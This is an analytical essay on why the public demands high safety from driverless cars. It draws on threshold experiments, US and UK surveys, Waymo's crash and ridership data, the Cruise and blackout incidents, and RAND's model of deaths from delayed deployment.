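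Only 11% of respondents would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver, and even fewer would ride with a human driver who was that safe. Yet Americans ride with ordinary Uber drivers all the time without asking for evidence that they are better than average. As in Tianjin, people asked for far more safety than they insist on in practice, from humans as well as machines. A clear preference for humans appeared only at higher safety levels, where fewer people would accept a machine that avoided 75% or 90% of accidents than an equally safe human.

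Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, equivalent to being about three times as safe as the average driver. People who thought they drove more safely than a given car were much less likely to accept it. For a car that avoids half of all accidents, their odds of accepting it were about a quarter of other participants' odds.

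The scale may have exaggerated these self-ratings. It started at "average", so nobody could rate their driving as below average. Shariff and colleagues also suspect that many people found the percentages awkward and answered as if they were ranks. If so, someone who answered 66 may have meant "I'm safer than two thirds of drivers", which is a more modest claim.

The second study therefore asked 896 people for percentile ranks. The median participant placed themselves at the 76th percentile, and people again set higher thresholds for machines than for human drivers at all but the lowest levels. But this questionnaire was confusing too. It asked how safe a driverless car would have to be before people would buy one, and explained this using lifetime chances of dying in a crash. Participants then gave a rank to complete a sentence about riding in the car. The top end of the scale read "Only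 if it were 100% safe", although even the highest percentile rank doesn't mean that a car never crashes.

With the new scale, self-ratings predicted the thresholds people set for machines less well. People who thought they drove better than half of all drivers had a little over half the odds of accepting a machine at that level that everyone else had. For a human driver, they had only about a seventh of the odds. Their opinion of their own driving seemed to matter far more when they were judging another person than a machine.

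### Whether modesty would lower the threshold

If people reject driverless cars because they overrate their own driving, correcting the overestimate should make them more accepting. The third study tested this in May 2018 with 1,925 online workers, two months after the Tempe crash. Half first read about the better-than-average effect, with driving as one of the examples. On average, they rated themselves at the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for those who had read nothing.

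Across the study, people wanted a machine driver to be at the 79th percentile on average, but a human driver only at the 68th. Those who had read about the effect set a lower threshold for human drivers, but their threshold for machines did not fall detectably. A small drop may have gone unnoticed, but reading about the effect clearly changed thresholds for machines less than those for humans. This is strong evidence against Slotkin's view that resistance to driverless cars comes mainly from an inflated view of oneself. One short lesson may also have changed what people wrote about their driving more than what they believed.

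Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found that most American drivers in an online sample wanted a driverless car to be safer than they believed themselves to be. They set this condition for feeling reasonably safe riding in one, for buying one, and even for allowing such cars on public roads. The last demand is odd, because good drivers would benefit if worse drivers switched to cars that were safer than those drivers.

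*Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others* (Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) found that Americans preferred less automation for themselves than for other people, both in a representative sample of 580 and in a second sample of 193. In a further experiment with 803 people, participants' higher opinions of their own driving explained the difference, and different opinions of the machines did not. This is compatible with the third study by Shariff and colleagues. An inflated view of their own driving can explain why people want less automation for themselves than for others, without explaining why they hold machines to a higher standard than human drivers.

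A lower opinion of other drivers doesn't seem to make people much more favourable to machine drivers either. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*, analysed a nationally representative 2024 Pew survey. Among people with similar general attitudes to AI, those more worried about dangerous driving in their area were slightly more likely to rate AI as a better driver than humans. But worried people were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their rating of it as a driver, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. A single survey can't show which attitude causes which, but this one gives carmakers little reason to expect that reminding people how badly others drive will make them more accepting of self-driving cars.

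### The people who would accept any machine

A few people were far more tolerant than the average. In the second study by Shariff and colleagues, 19 people said they would ride in a driverless car even if it ranked among the very worst drivers in the country, while only one person said this about a human driver. The groups asked about each kind of driver were almost the same size, so careless answers alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Shariff and colleagues suggest that the 19 may include enthusiasts who would be excited to ride whatever the safety record.

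They made up about 4% of those asked about machines. If the same share of American adults felt this way, they would number around ten million, several times the number of FSD subscriptions worldwide.

But some of the 19 may have meant the opposite of what the researchers recorded. A person who would never ride in a driverless car might have set the slider to zero to say "no". Two surveys from the Driverless Futures research project give this some support. In *A survey of UK public attitudes*, 861 of 4,860 people said either that driverless cars need only be as safe as an average driver or that their safety "doesn't matter". Of these 861, 76% had said earlier that they would be uncomfortable riding in one. *A survey of US public attitudes* found a similar pattern among 1,890 Americans. In both countries, the people most positive about the technology tended to demand more safety than others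 did.

Early buyers of FSD resemble the supposed enthusiasts in that many paid before it had any safety record. But they were buying a system they would supervise, and many probably expected it to make them safer. Such a buyer could require a very high level of safety and believe the car already provides it, without being willing to ride in a car that ranks among the worst drivers in the country. Researchers could distinguish these attitudes by asking FSD subscribers how safe the system must be and how safe they think it is.

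### Later surveys and the effect of wording

Larger surveys have also found high demands for safety. In both Driverless Futures surveys, about 61% of people wanted driverless cars to be much safer than the safest human driver or never to cause a serious collision. Experts on the technology set a lower standard. Pew Research Center's *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars* (2022) reported strong support for testing driverless cars to a higher standard than ordinary cars.

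A British survey from December 2024 found much more willingness to use cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes how the consultancy DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people about cars at four levels of safety, each compared with a "competent and careful" human driver.

| Safety of the automated car | Willing to use it |
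| --- | --- |
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

More than half of the British respondents would use a car that was slightly safer than a careful driver, whereas 11% of the Americans in the first study by Shariff and colleagues would ride in one that was 10% safer than an average driver. The British standard is stricter, so one would expect fewer people to accept it. Differences between countries and years may play a part, but the way the question was asked probably matters more. In the British survey, people said whether they would use a car described in words. In the American study, they chose a minimum on a slider, and many people will be reluctant to choose a number near the bottom of a safety scale. If the method can make this much difference, a regulator should not write any one of these numbers into law.

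Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, but sets no numerical threshold. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) used workshops in three parts of Britain, run by DG Cities and its partners, to find out what people take this standard to mean. Participants talked about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and slowing down in poor conditions, and rarely about casualty rates. When they discussed particular collisions, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. Someone who thinks this way could decide that a self-driving car had failed the standard after one foolish mistake, even if it crashed a tenth as often as human drivers do.

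A single threshold also leaves out who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would halve, but pedestrians would be worse off. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk* argues against judging automated cars by total risk alone, partly for this reason. Most of the threshold experiments asked people to think as passengers or buyers, so they provide little evidence of what pedestrians would demand.

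### Promising safety

Shariff and colleagues think companies may be making a mistake by promoting driverless cars mainly as a way to save lives. One of their reasons is betrayal aversion, the tendency to react especially badly when something that is supposed to protect people harms them. In experiments published in 2003, people awarded larger damages to victims of a fire caused by a smoke alarm than to victims of one caused by a refrigerator. They also preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. The second vaccine would have left about half as many people worse off.

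By this reasoning, a fatal crash does more damage to a company that has promised to prevent 90% of road deaths than to one that has promised an easier commute. Shariff and colleagues suggest talking more about convenience, which is also what Tesla's customers say they value. But Shariff and colleagues did not test betrayal aversion with cars, and Suraci reports evidence that promises of safety work. In a second DG Cities survey, from February 2025, support for the widespread introduction of automated cars was nearly twice as high when people read that the cars would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% as when they read that the cars would not change the number. A safety promise could win support at first and still make people angrier when a car kills someone. To test this, researchers would have to make the promise to a group of people and later tell the same people about a crash.

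Public acceptance also depends on whether people believe a driverless car is safe. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 61% of Americans thought a car with an average human driver was safer to encounter at a crosswalk, and only 11% chose a driverless car. A driverless car could be safe enough to meet the threshold of everyone in that 61% without their knowing it. In the British workshops, people openly distrusted safety information that came directly from manufacturers, and put the most trust in independent certification and data from real roads.

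## Driverless taxis: low trust, few riders and a strong safety record

Driverless taxis have to be safe without a human supervisor. The best evidence suggests that those run by Waymo, the largest American operator and a sister company of Google, injure people far less often per mile than human drivers do. Most Americans still say they don't want to ride in a driverless taxi.

### What people say about riding

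For about ten years, AAA has asked American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. In early 2017, 78% said yes (Gajanan, 2017, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*). The share fell to 63% by the end of that year. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported a rise to 73% soon after the Tempe crash, and *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* gives 71% for the next survey.

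In the later surveys, public fear doesn't closely follow notorious crashes. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* shows fear rising from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, a bigger jump than in 2018, although no crash as famous as the one in Tempe happened in between. Fear then fell to 66% in early 2024, about three months after a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

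In AAA's January 2025 survey, 61% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust one, according to InsideEVs. The share who were afraid had fallen from 66%, but the drop could be chance, since AAA interviewed only 888 drivers and the margin of error was 4.4 points. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* adds that 53% said they would not choose to ride in a driverless taxi.

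Newer surveys report very different headline figures, mostly because their respondents and questions differed. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro's *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the largest international survey, and MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes the local one. The table also includes Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*, which analyses the TBD National Center's survey, and JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026).

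| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 American adults | Comfort riding | 71% uncomfortable, 23% at least somewhat comfortable |
| TBD National Center, February–March 2026 | 8,567 American adults | Comfort riding alone | 25% comfortable |
| JD Power, April 2026 | 2,898 American vehicle owners | Comfort riding | Fewer than 25% comfortable |
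| YouGov, May 2026 | 1,112 American adult citizens | Feeling safe as a passenger | 61% unsafe, 29% safe |
| University of Southern California (USC), February–May 2026 | 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County | Safety from crashes | 9% rated them safe |
| International Social Survey Programme, 2022–2026 | About 42,000 adults in 29 countries | Comfort riding, from 0 to 10 | 57% uncomfortable (0 to 3) |

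In all three of the first surveys, about a quarter of Americans are comfortable with the idea of riding. Pew's 23% includes the 16% who chose "somewhat comfortable", and only 7% picked either of the two stronger answers (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026).

The Los Angeles result may look like an outlier partly because the USC researchers asked people to rate safety rather than comfort, and partly because the respondents rated other things harshly too. Only 17% considered ordinary Uber and Lyft rides safe from crime. Still, driverless taxis got the lowest crash-safety rating of any form of transport in the survey. The researchers couldn't tell whether people distrusted Waymo's software or the other drivers on Los Angeles roads.

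Bautista and colleagues put Americans above the 29-country average for discomfort with driverless cars, but Americans are not unusually hostile by world standards. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable. Differences between countries accounted for only 5–7% of the variation across the three AI topics in the study, so nationality is a poor guide to a person's views. Britain was not among the 29 countries, but *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) describes Britons as the most uncomfortable about riding in a driverless car.

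Survey results are mixed on whether Americans are warming to the technology. JD Power's index, which combines questions on comfort and buying intentions, was 39 out of 100 in both 2024 and 2026. Over the same two years, the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, so better understanding did not bring more confidence. In YouGov's surveys, however, the share enthusiastic about driverless cars rose from 25% in September 2025 to 32% in May 2026. That rise is slightly more than chance would easily explain, and another survey or two will be needed to show whether it lasts.

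### Supervised and driverless cars in the same survey

Most polls ask about only one kind of automation, so comparing attitudes to supervised and driverless cars usually means comparing different samples. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) avoids this problem. Each year, about 2,000 people watched a video explaining the levels of automation and then answered questions about them. The analysis covers only licensed drivers who said they understood at least something about the subject.

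Asked which level they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no object, 20% to 26% of drivers chose Level 2, which requires the driver to supervise. It was the only level whose share grew by a statistically significant amount. Trust in Level 2 to avoid a crash also rose, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Over time, more drivers said they would feel safest in a Level 2 car, and fewer said so of Level 4.

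Over the same years, drivers became less comfortable with the idea of riding in a fully automated taxi, bus or personal car. Concerns about Level 2 systems fell on every item in the survey, from price to hacking. In 2025, 47% were very or extremely concerned that a Level 2 system would malfunction, compared with 81% for Level 5.

The same 316 drivers took the survey in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025, so a shift in their answers can't come from a change in who answered. The foundation published how many of them moved between each pair of levels, and the later shares in this table are calculated from those figures.

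| Preferred level | 2019–2020 | 2024–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 (little or no automation) | 20% | 22% |
| 2 (supervised) | 24% | 32% |
| 3 (driver on standby) | 22% | 21% |
| 4 or 5 (driverless) | 34% | 25% |

More than half of those who had first preferred Level 4 or Level 5 later chose a lower level. Some of that movement means little, because people who start at the top of a scale can only move down, and careless answers tend to land nearer the middle. But careless answers would also move people from the middle to the top, so they can't easily explain why the driverless share fell by nine points overall. Ageing might explain some of the fall, since these drivers were about five years older the second time and older drivers tend to prefer Level 2. The group is also small and does not represent the country.

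Americans have been growing more comfortable with automation that a driver must watch and less comfortable with automation that works unsupervised. Familiarity is one likely reason, since most newer cars have the two features that make up a Level 2 system. The survey also described Level 2 as a system in which the driver is in control at all times, so people may have chosen it for that control without thinking about the system's failures.

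Control can't be the whole explanation, because comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose over the period, even though passengers have never controlled them. Perhaps trains seem less likely to go wrong because they run on rails, or perhaps people are used to riding them as passengers. The AAA Foundation suspects that people became less comfortable with driverless taxis because of news coverage of incidents such as the taxis driving past stopped school buses and through police scenes, but it did not test this. Also, its questions were about cars that can drive anywhere at any time, which no company yet operates.

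### How many people ride

Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to Oh's *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. The number rose to 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026, when the company was operating in ten markets, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

Growth since then is harder to follow. According to FutureSearch, Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, left the weekly ride figure out of two quarterly calls with investors, and on 17 November 2026 a Waymo spokesperson would say only that it was "over half a million". Sacra reports that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 14 cities by then. If the weekly total was still close to 500,000, each car averaged about 18 rides a day.

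In the TBD National Center's survey, younger and more educated people were more likely to have ridden in a self-driving car. Among people aged 25 to 44, 13% had done so, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over. The figures were 18% for people with graduate degrees and 3% for those with some college education. In Los Angeles County, 5% of residents had used a driverless taxi in the past year, while 28% had used a service like Uber. Waymo serves only part of the county, so many of the residents who hadn't used a driverless taxi would have had to travel to find one.

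Ridership can also be used to check the polls. The weekly counts total roughly 20 to 25 million rides by February 2026. Pew's 5% of adults would be about 13 million people, the TBD National Center's 7% about 19 million, and Gallup's 10%, from October 2025, about 27 million. Some rides carry two or three people, but many customers ride repeatedly. Gallup's figure is especially hard to believe unless respondents were counting something else, such as a trip in a friend's Tesla.

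Pew may have got a lower figure because it asked "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", and someone who had taken one ride on holiday might well answer no. The "riders" in these polls probably still include some people who have never been in a driverless taxi.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's researchers published the most detailed peer-reviewed comparison of the company's taxis with human drivers in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, led by Kristofer Kusano. It covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers estimated how often human drivers crash in the same places, on the same kinds of street, and counted every crash involving a Waymo car regardless of who caused it.

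The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, but such crashes are rare, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with those for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims. They had two injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance. An insurer has reason to get these numbers right, but Waymo employees co-wrote this study too.

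The main technical dispute is about unreported crashes. Waymo has to report even minor collisions to the federal government, but human drivers often don't report theirs, so the researchers raised the human crash rate to compensate. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes. If Waymo's taxis have 80% fewer injury crashes after this correction, they would still have about 70% fewer without it. An error in the adjustment could therefore change the size of Waymo's advantage but could hardly reverse it.

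By September 2025, Waymo's cars had not driven far enough to show whether they reduce deaths. They had covered about 127 million miles without a driver. At the national average, that distance would involve about 1.4 deaths, so a count of zero or three would prove very little. The comparison also doesn't cover other companies' taxis or show how Waymo's cars would do in snow, or on freeways, where they have only recently begun carrying the public.

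News reports can easily make driverless taxis seem safer than the evidence supports. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* repeats Waymo's claim of "90% fewer crashes", but the company publishes that figure for crashes causing serious injury or worse. Newsio's *Waymo crosses 450,000 weekly paid rides* (2025) quotes an investor's letter calling the service "10x safer than human drivers", without specifying which crashes the investor meant.

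Even with these reservations, Waymo probably meets most of the safety thresholds that people set in the experiments, at least for injuries. Yet when YouGov asked what would happen to deaths and injuries if driverless cars became widespread, 34% of Americans expected an increase and 21% a decrease. Much of the public resistance may come from people believing that driverless cars are far more dangerous than those now on the road actually are.

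### The pedestrian Cruise dragged

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The human driver fled. The woman survived with serious injuries.

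Cruise's first public statements described the other driver and the taxi's braking but left out the dragging. The next day, its staff played a video of the crash for regulators without mentioning the dragging. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that the staff had meant to let the video "speak for itself", and that a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the crucial part. California's DMV said it had not seen the dragging at that meeting.

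On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November. The company later paid NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors gave up on driverless taxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

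Use of Cruise's taxis fell to zero because the service stopped, so the drop doesn't show whether passengers would have kept riding. Waymo, which operated in the same city, is more informative. Its ridership across all its cities reached 50,000 a week about seven months after the crash and grew tenfold over the next two years. However, Waymo had a long waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024, so its cars there would have been just as full even if the crash had frightened off a fifth of the people waiting.

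### Stalled cars in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company, but sometimes a car sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the replies were late, and cars sat in intersections, blocking traffic. Waymo suspended the service that evening and restarted it the next day.

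Crash statistics would not include this failure. As far as is known, the stalled cars hurt nobody, but a taxi stuck in an intersection can hold up a fire engine. People also have reason to fear this kind of failure from software, because the stalled cars all had to wait for help from the same office. The thousands of human drivers who met the same dark signals did not, though some were surely confused.

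City officials were angry, and a member of the Board of Supervisors called for a hearing. State regulators said they were looking into the incident but let Waymo keep its permits. Waymo publicly explained what had gone wrong and promised software that would account for widespread power cuts.

The Cruise and Waymo incidents don't establish that regulators forgive failure but punish concealment, because they differed in both harm and candour. The DMV's stated grounds for acting against Cruise did include the company's dealings with officials, which supports the idea that regulators punish concealment. But Cruise's taxi had also badly injured someone, while Waymo's had mostly caused a traffic jam, so the comparison can't show whether harm or candour mattered more.

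Waymo's weekly ride counts don't show that riders left after the blackout. An investor estimated 450,000 rides a week in early December, before the blackout, and Waymo reported "more than 400,000" in early February. Because the first figure is an estimate and the second is a minimum, the difference may not be a real fall. By late March, Waymo was reporting 500,000. Its February openings in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando would have hidden a moderate drop in San Francisco, but a lasting collapse in the city is very unlikely.

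The same growth followed another incident that January, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Kothari reports that federal officials were investigating and that, according to NHTSA, the child had suddenly come out from behind a parked SUV. As with Tesla's subscriptions, national totals show little beyond the fact that riders did not leave in large numbers.

### Whether exposure makes people more accepting

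People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more positive about them than people who haven't. In the TBD National Center's survey, 72% of riders said they would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. JD Power's *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles* reports a similar gap for 2024, with confidence at 76% among riders and 20% in the general population, and attributes it to "just one ride".

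These figures don't show that riding changed anyone's mind, since the first customers may have already liked the idea. About 25% of Americans are comfortable with it and only about 7% say they have ridden, so comfortable people could account for all the riders. The riders' youth and education also support this explanation, since both are associated with greater comfort among the general public.

Comparing places avoids part of this problem, because people don't usually choose their city for its taxis. Kothari describes a survey of more than 3,000 American consumers in which 52% of those in Waymo's service areas thought driverless taxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% in those areas would let their children ride in one, compared with 12% elsewhere. GWI's *Autonomous vehicles* (2025) found that 30% of Californians were very or extremely comfortable with riding,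 compared with 17% of Americans overall. YouGov found that 44% of people in the Northeast were "very worried" about driverless cars, compared with 22% in the West, where most of the early services have been.

JD Power found in 2024 that 34% of non-riders in cities with driverless taxis were confident in them, compared with 20% of the general population. Keen people riding first would not by itself explain this gap, because it should leave the non-riders in those cities less confident than average. Seeing the cars every day may reassure people who never ride in one.

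Or the cities may have been different to begin with. Companies launch where the weather is good, the laws are favorable and many people like new technology. A poll taken in San Francisco before the first driverless taxi arrived might have found the same enthusiasm. Exposure also has a limited effect on trust. More than a year after Waymo opened to the public in Los Angeles, 9% of the county's residents rated the taxis safe from crashes.

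National trends can't settle the question either. If the arrival of taxis raised local support by 18 points, the full gap in Kothari's survey, and they reached another 5% of the population in one year, national support would rise by less than one point. None of these polls could detect so small a change. A much better test would be to survey the same people before and after a launch, along with people in similar cities still waiting for one. The four launches in February 2026 would have been a good opportunity.

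Experience also seems to affect some attitudes but not others. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport as more reliable. But three quarters of Americans wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and riders shared this preference.

### Objections that a safer taxi would not answer

People oppose driverless taxis because they fear job losses as well as crashes. When YouGov asked about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% of Americans chose job losses for human drivers, and the same share chose technical malfunctions. In Britain, job losses were the greatest fear, according to Jervis. Making the taxis safer would not address this objection and might even strengthen it, because more reliable taxis can replace more drivers.

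In JD Power's survey, 30% said automated vehicles would not be valuable to them at any stage of life. In YouGov's list of advantages, 45% chose not having to tip and 40% chose availability at all hours, while only 17% chose fewer accidents.

Women in Los Angeles were more likely to consider driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime than rides with a human driver (21% compared with 13%). But in the survey that Kothari describes, even in Waymo's service areas, 56% of women said the technology worried them more than harassment by a driver. Elsewhere, 69% said so.

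It is harder to tell how much concern about jobs affects what people do. YouGov's respondents could tick as many disadvantages as they liked, so ticking job losses need not reflect strong concern. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* describes an analysis of 4,631 adults from a Pew panel, about 85% of whom expected driverless cars to lead to job losses. Those with more education and income were more willing to ride, but also more likely to think that the technology would disrupt jobs and widen inequality. Many of them, it seems, would take a driverless taxi even though they disapprove of its effect on drivers.

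## Whether waiting for safer machines costs lives

Most participants in the threshold experiments wanted a driverless car to be much safer than the average driver before they would ride in it. If cars that are only slightly safer would prevent deaths, waiting for better ones means more people die. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the American research institute RAND tried to estimate how many more.

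### How the RAND model works

Kalra and Groves compared letting companies sell driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model calculates the number of road deaths each year, with and without driverless cars, from the user's assumptions. The user chooses how much people drive, how quickly ordinary cars get safer, when driverless cars go on sale, how fast they spread, how safe they are at first and later, and whether companies can upgrade cars they have already sold. The model doesn't predict any of these things, as Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*.

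Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that selling self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers could save thousands more lives over 15 years than waiting for safer ones, and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30. Selling early saved more lives in nearly all of the 500 modeled futures in the short term and in all of them in the long term.

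RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. Buyers trust these more, so the cars reach 80% of driving in 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

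Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the work. Anyone can check the arithmetic, so the assumptions deserve more scrutiny than Kalra's motives.

### Which assumptions matter

A much simpler version of the model shows where the difference comes from. The lives saved in a year are

deaths without the machines × share of miles the machines drive × reduction in deaths per mile.

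If 36,640 people would otherwise die in crashes, self-driving systems that halve the risk and drive a fifth of all miles would save 36,640 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3,664 lives.

Suppose that deaths would otherwise stay at 36,640 a year, the estimate for 2025. Suppose also that cars launched now start out 10% safer and take 40 years to reach 80% of miles driven, while cars launched later are 90% safer from the start and reach that share in 30 years. All of these trends are linear, and software updates improve old cars as well as new ones.

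| Policy | Lives saved in 15 years | Lives saved in 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch now; cars become 90% safer over 15 years | 52,000 | 275,000 |
| Launch now; cars stay 10% safer | 8,000 | 33,000 |
| Wait 20 years for cars that are 90% safer | 0 | 44,000 |
| Wait 15 years for cars that are 90% safer | 0 | 99,000 |
| Wait 5 years for cars that are 90% safer | 44,000 | 275,000 |

Launching now would save about 770,000 lives over 50 years, while waiting 20 years would save about 396,000. The ratio is nearly the same as in RAND's two futures, although RAND's totals are higher, partly because Kalra and Groves assumed Americans would drive more.

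Almost all the benefit of launching now comes from later improvement. If the cars stayed only 10% safer than human drivers, launching them now would save fewer lives over 30 years than waiting 20 years for better ones. Their initial safety hardly matters. Cars that began 10% more dangerous than human drivers, and reached 90% safer on the same date, would still save about 269,000 lives over 30 years, with fewer than 30 extra deaths in the first 18 months. Anyone who accepts the argument for launching cars that are 10% safer has to explain why it would not also justify launching cars that are 10% more dangerous.

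Kalra and Groves also assumed that cars improve faster once the public is using them, because their software learns from experience and test fleets are small. In the table, this assumption explains the difference between waiting 15 years and waiting 20, and it accounts for 55,000 of the 231,000 lives lost by waiting 20 years, or about a quarter. Most of the loss occurs because people can't start switching to the cars until they go on sale.

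The learning assumption matters more if testing alone could produce very safe cars quickly. If the wait is only five years, the two policies tie, or nearly tie if cars already on sale would improve that fast too. Kalra and Groves likewise found that deaths could be similar under both policies if the cars improved rapidly without wide use, but they thought this implausible.

Waymo's figures suggest that its cars already crash less than human drivers, so waiting for safer ones could cost lives. Waymo (2017) reported that safety-related disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the software, fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per thousand miles between 2015 and 2016, years before it had a public service. Disengagements are a crude measure because they depend on where a company tests, and Waymo's later crash record is better evidence. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less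 than humans*, gives the company's figures for 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, about as far as Americans drive in three quarters of an hour. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse.

One company seems to have come close to what RAND called "nearly perfect", at least for injuries in the places it serves, while doing a tiny share of the country's driving. This took many years, as the project began in 2009, and some of the learning happened with paying passengers on board. This approach falls between selling cars to everyone when they are 10% safer and keeping them all on the test track.

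### The case that the public's standard is a costly bias

In July 2026, Slotkin argued that demanding near-perfect machines is a mistake that kills people, because self-driving cars are safer than human drivers and distrust based on an illusion slows their adoption. If the day Waymo's cars stalled in the San Francisco blackout was an average one, about 115 Americans died in ordinary crashes that day, and those deaths did not make the news. The 2025 estimate works out to about 100 deaths a day.

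Slotkin's best precedent is the airbag. Early airbags sometimes killed people in minor crashes, mostly children and small adults sitting too close. Regulators kept airbags in cars and let manufacturers reduce their force. By NHTSA's estimate, frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1975 and 2017, and they had killed about 320 people by 2009. Rejecting airbags because of their known failures would have led to far more deaths than it prevented.

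Few lives are at stake for now, because driverless cars do so little of the driving. If they cut deaths by 80%, each 1% of American driving they took over would save about 290 lives a year. To save 20,000 a year, they would have to do about two thirds of all driving. Waymo's cars drove roughly 143 million miles in the nine months to June 2026, and average human drivers would have had one or two deaths over that distance. If greater public demand had doubled the size of the service, it could have saved at most another one or two lives. Distrust would lead to a large number of deaths only if it slowed adoption for many years.

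It is also unclear how many of the deaths caused by waiting would be due to the public's safety standard, since Waymo's injury record probably meets it already. For people who wrongly think the cars are dangerous, evidence they trust would help more than a lower standard.

### Who bears the remaining risk

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the engineer Phil Koopman imagines that all cars become driverless and annual deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but everyone who dies is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Koopman admits that nothing like this will happen, but uses the example to argue that people can object to such a result even when they understand that fewer people die.

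Koopman would also allow imperfect driverless cars on the road, as long as they met several minimum standards at once. A car should be no worse than human drivers overall, put no identifiable group at substantially greater risk, obey the rules of the road unless it has a good reason not to, and never do anything that would cost a human driver their licence. This is closer to RAND's position than it first appears, but the two disagree about whether lives saved in one place can make up for a failure in another.

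The published data suggest that Waymo has not shifted risk to people outside its cars. Sataua gives a 93% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians, and an earlier Waymo release gave reductions of 85% for cyclists and 81% for motorcyclists. If those figures hold, the objection does not apply to Waymo's current service. The objection is still a good reason to require such breakdowns from every company, and in finer detail, because a category as broad as "pedestrians" could hide a problem with children or road workers.

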